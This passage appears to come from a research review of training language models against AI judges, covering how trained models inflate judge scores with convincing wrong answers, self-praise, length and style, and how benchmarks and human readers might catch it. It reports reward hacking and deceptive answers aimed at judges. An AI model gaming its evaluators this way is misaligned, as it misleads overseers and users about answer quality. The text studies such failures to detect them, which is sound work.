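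The models' accuracy was low because the researchers had suppressed their written reasoning. Low accuracy leaves more room for exploitation, since a judge can overrate a model only on wrong answers. When the same model reasoned normally and got about 84% right, the gap between its pass rate and its accuracy after training was under nine points. Results also varied by chance, with inflation appearing in three of five runs with a Gemma model.

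Shi and colleagues' reference-free self-judge has the same weakness, especially on problems that an 8-billion-parameter model usually gets wrong. On tasks the model already does well, such as writing a short email, it makes fewer convincing mistakes for the judge to reward.

### What a judge-scored benchmark can miss

Shi and colleagues' main results rely on scores from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, with no human evaluation of the trained models. Using different judges for training and testing helps to detect tricks that work on only one model. The benchmark judges were not given DeepSeek-V3's references or RefEval's directions, so the trained models were also tested under different judging instructions from those used in training.

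A different judge does not necessarily provide an independent check. A model trained against a small Qwen judge also misled GPT-4.1. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, judges from three model families unanimously accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created such a failure on purpose. They trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions, once with an ordinary judge and once with a bonus for answers that praised themselves. The bonus reduced the model's score on an instruction-following test from 33.3 to 23.7. Its Arena-Hard score was 10.5, compared with 8.5 without the bonus. That difference is small and may be noise, but the damage did not show up in the Arena-Hard score.

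A benchmark can also miss faults that its criteria leave out. Even with the stronger judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, models preferred the trained model's answers when given the rubric, but the untrained model's answers when not. The trained model covered more rubric items, but its answers had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

#### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or answers that resemble them. In Shi and colleagues' training, the same model writes all five answers, so the judge cannot favour one author over another. It may still favour the answers most typical of its own style, which would gradually make the model's writing less varied. A reference from another model provides a standard outside that style.

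On AlpacaEval, self-preference should lower the scores of Shi and colleagues' models, because GPT-4 Turbo compares their answers with its own. Self-preference could have a similar but weaker effect on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o compares their answers with those of an older GPT-4 model.

The models might have learned a style from the references that GPT judges score highly. If those judges simply favoured text from their own model family, references written by GPT-4o-mini should have worked especially well. They worked much worse than DeepSeek-V3's on AlpacaEval but about as well on Arena-Hard, so some family preference is possible there. These comparisons cannot separate style from quality, because the two sets of references differ in both.

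#### Length

Writing longer answers is the best-known way for a model to win a judge's preference without writing better ones. RefEval's directions counter this during training only if the judge follows them, and a long reference could still make long answers look better.

AlpacaEval corrects its final scores for length. Suppose that, in its regression, the model contributes 0.4 to the log-odds of a win on a typical instruction and its longer answers contribute 0.6. The uncorrected win rate is $\sigma(0.4 + 0.6)$, about 73%. Setting the length term to zero gives $\sigma(0.4)$, about 60%.

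The length correction reduces the reward for padding, but it doesn't distinguish padding from useful extra text. It also doesn't correct for other features that can raise the score, such as headings, a confident tone or self-praise. Shi and colleagues' Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for length, so longer answers could account for some of the gains on that benchmark.

Arena-Hard-V2 has a broader correction for style, but it did not expose the deceptive answers in Liu and colleagues' study. The model trained with the pairwise judge won more than 95% of its comparisons without the correction. The scores of 90.8% and 86.2%, which are close to o3's, include the correction.

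#### What human readers could add

People could directly compare answers from the models trained with and without references. If they preferred the reference-guided model's answers 55% of the time, a study would need about 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Chang and colleagues' human evaluation of BLEU as a reward used 120 instructions, far too few to reliably detect a difference of that size.

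Checking for blatant deception takes much less work. If someone read 100 randomly chosen answers and found none that tried to mislead the judge, the true share of such answers would probably be below 3%.
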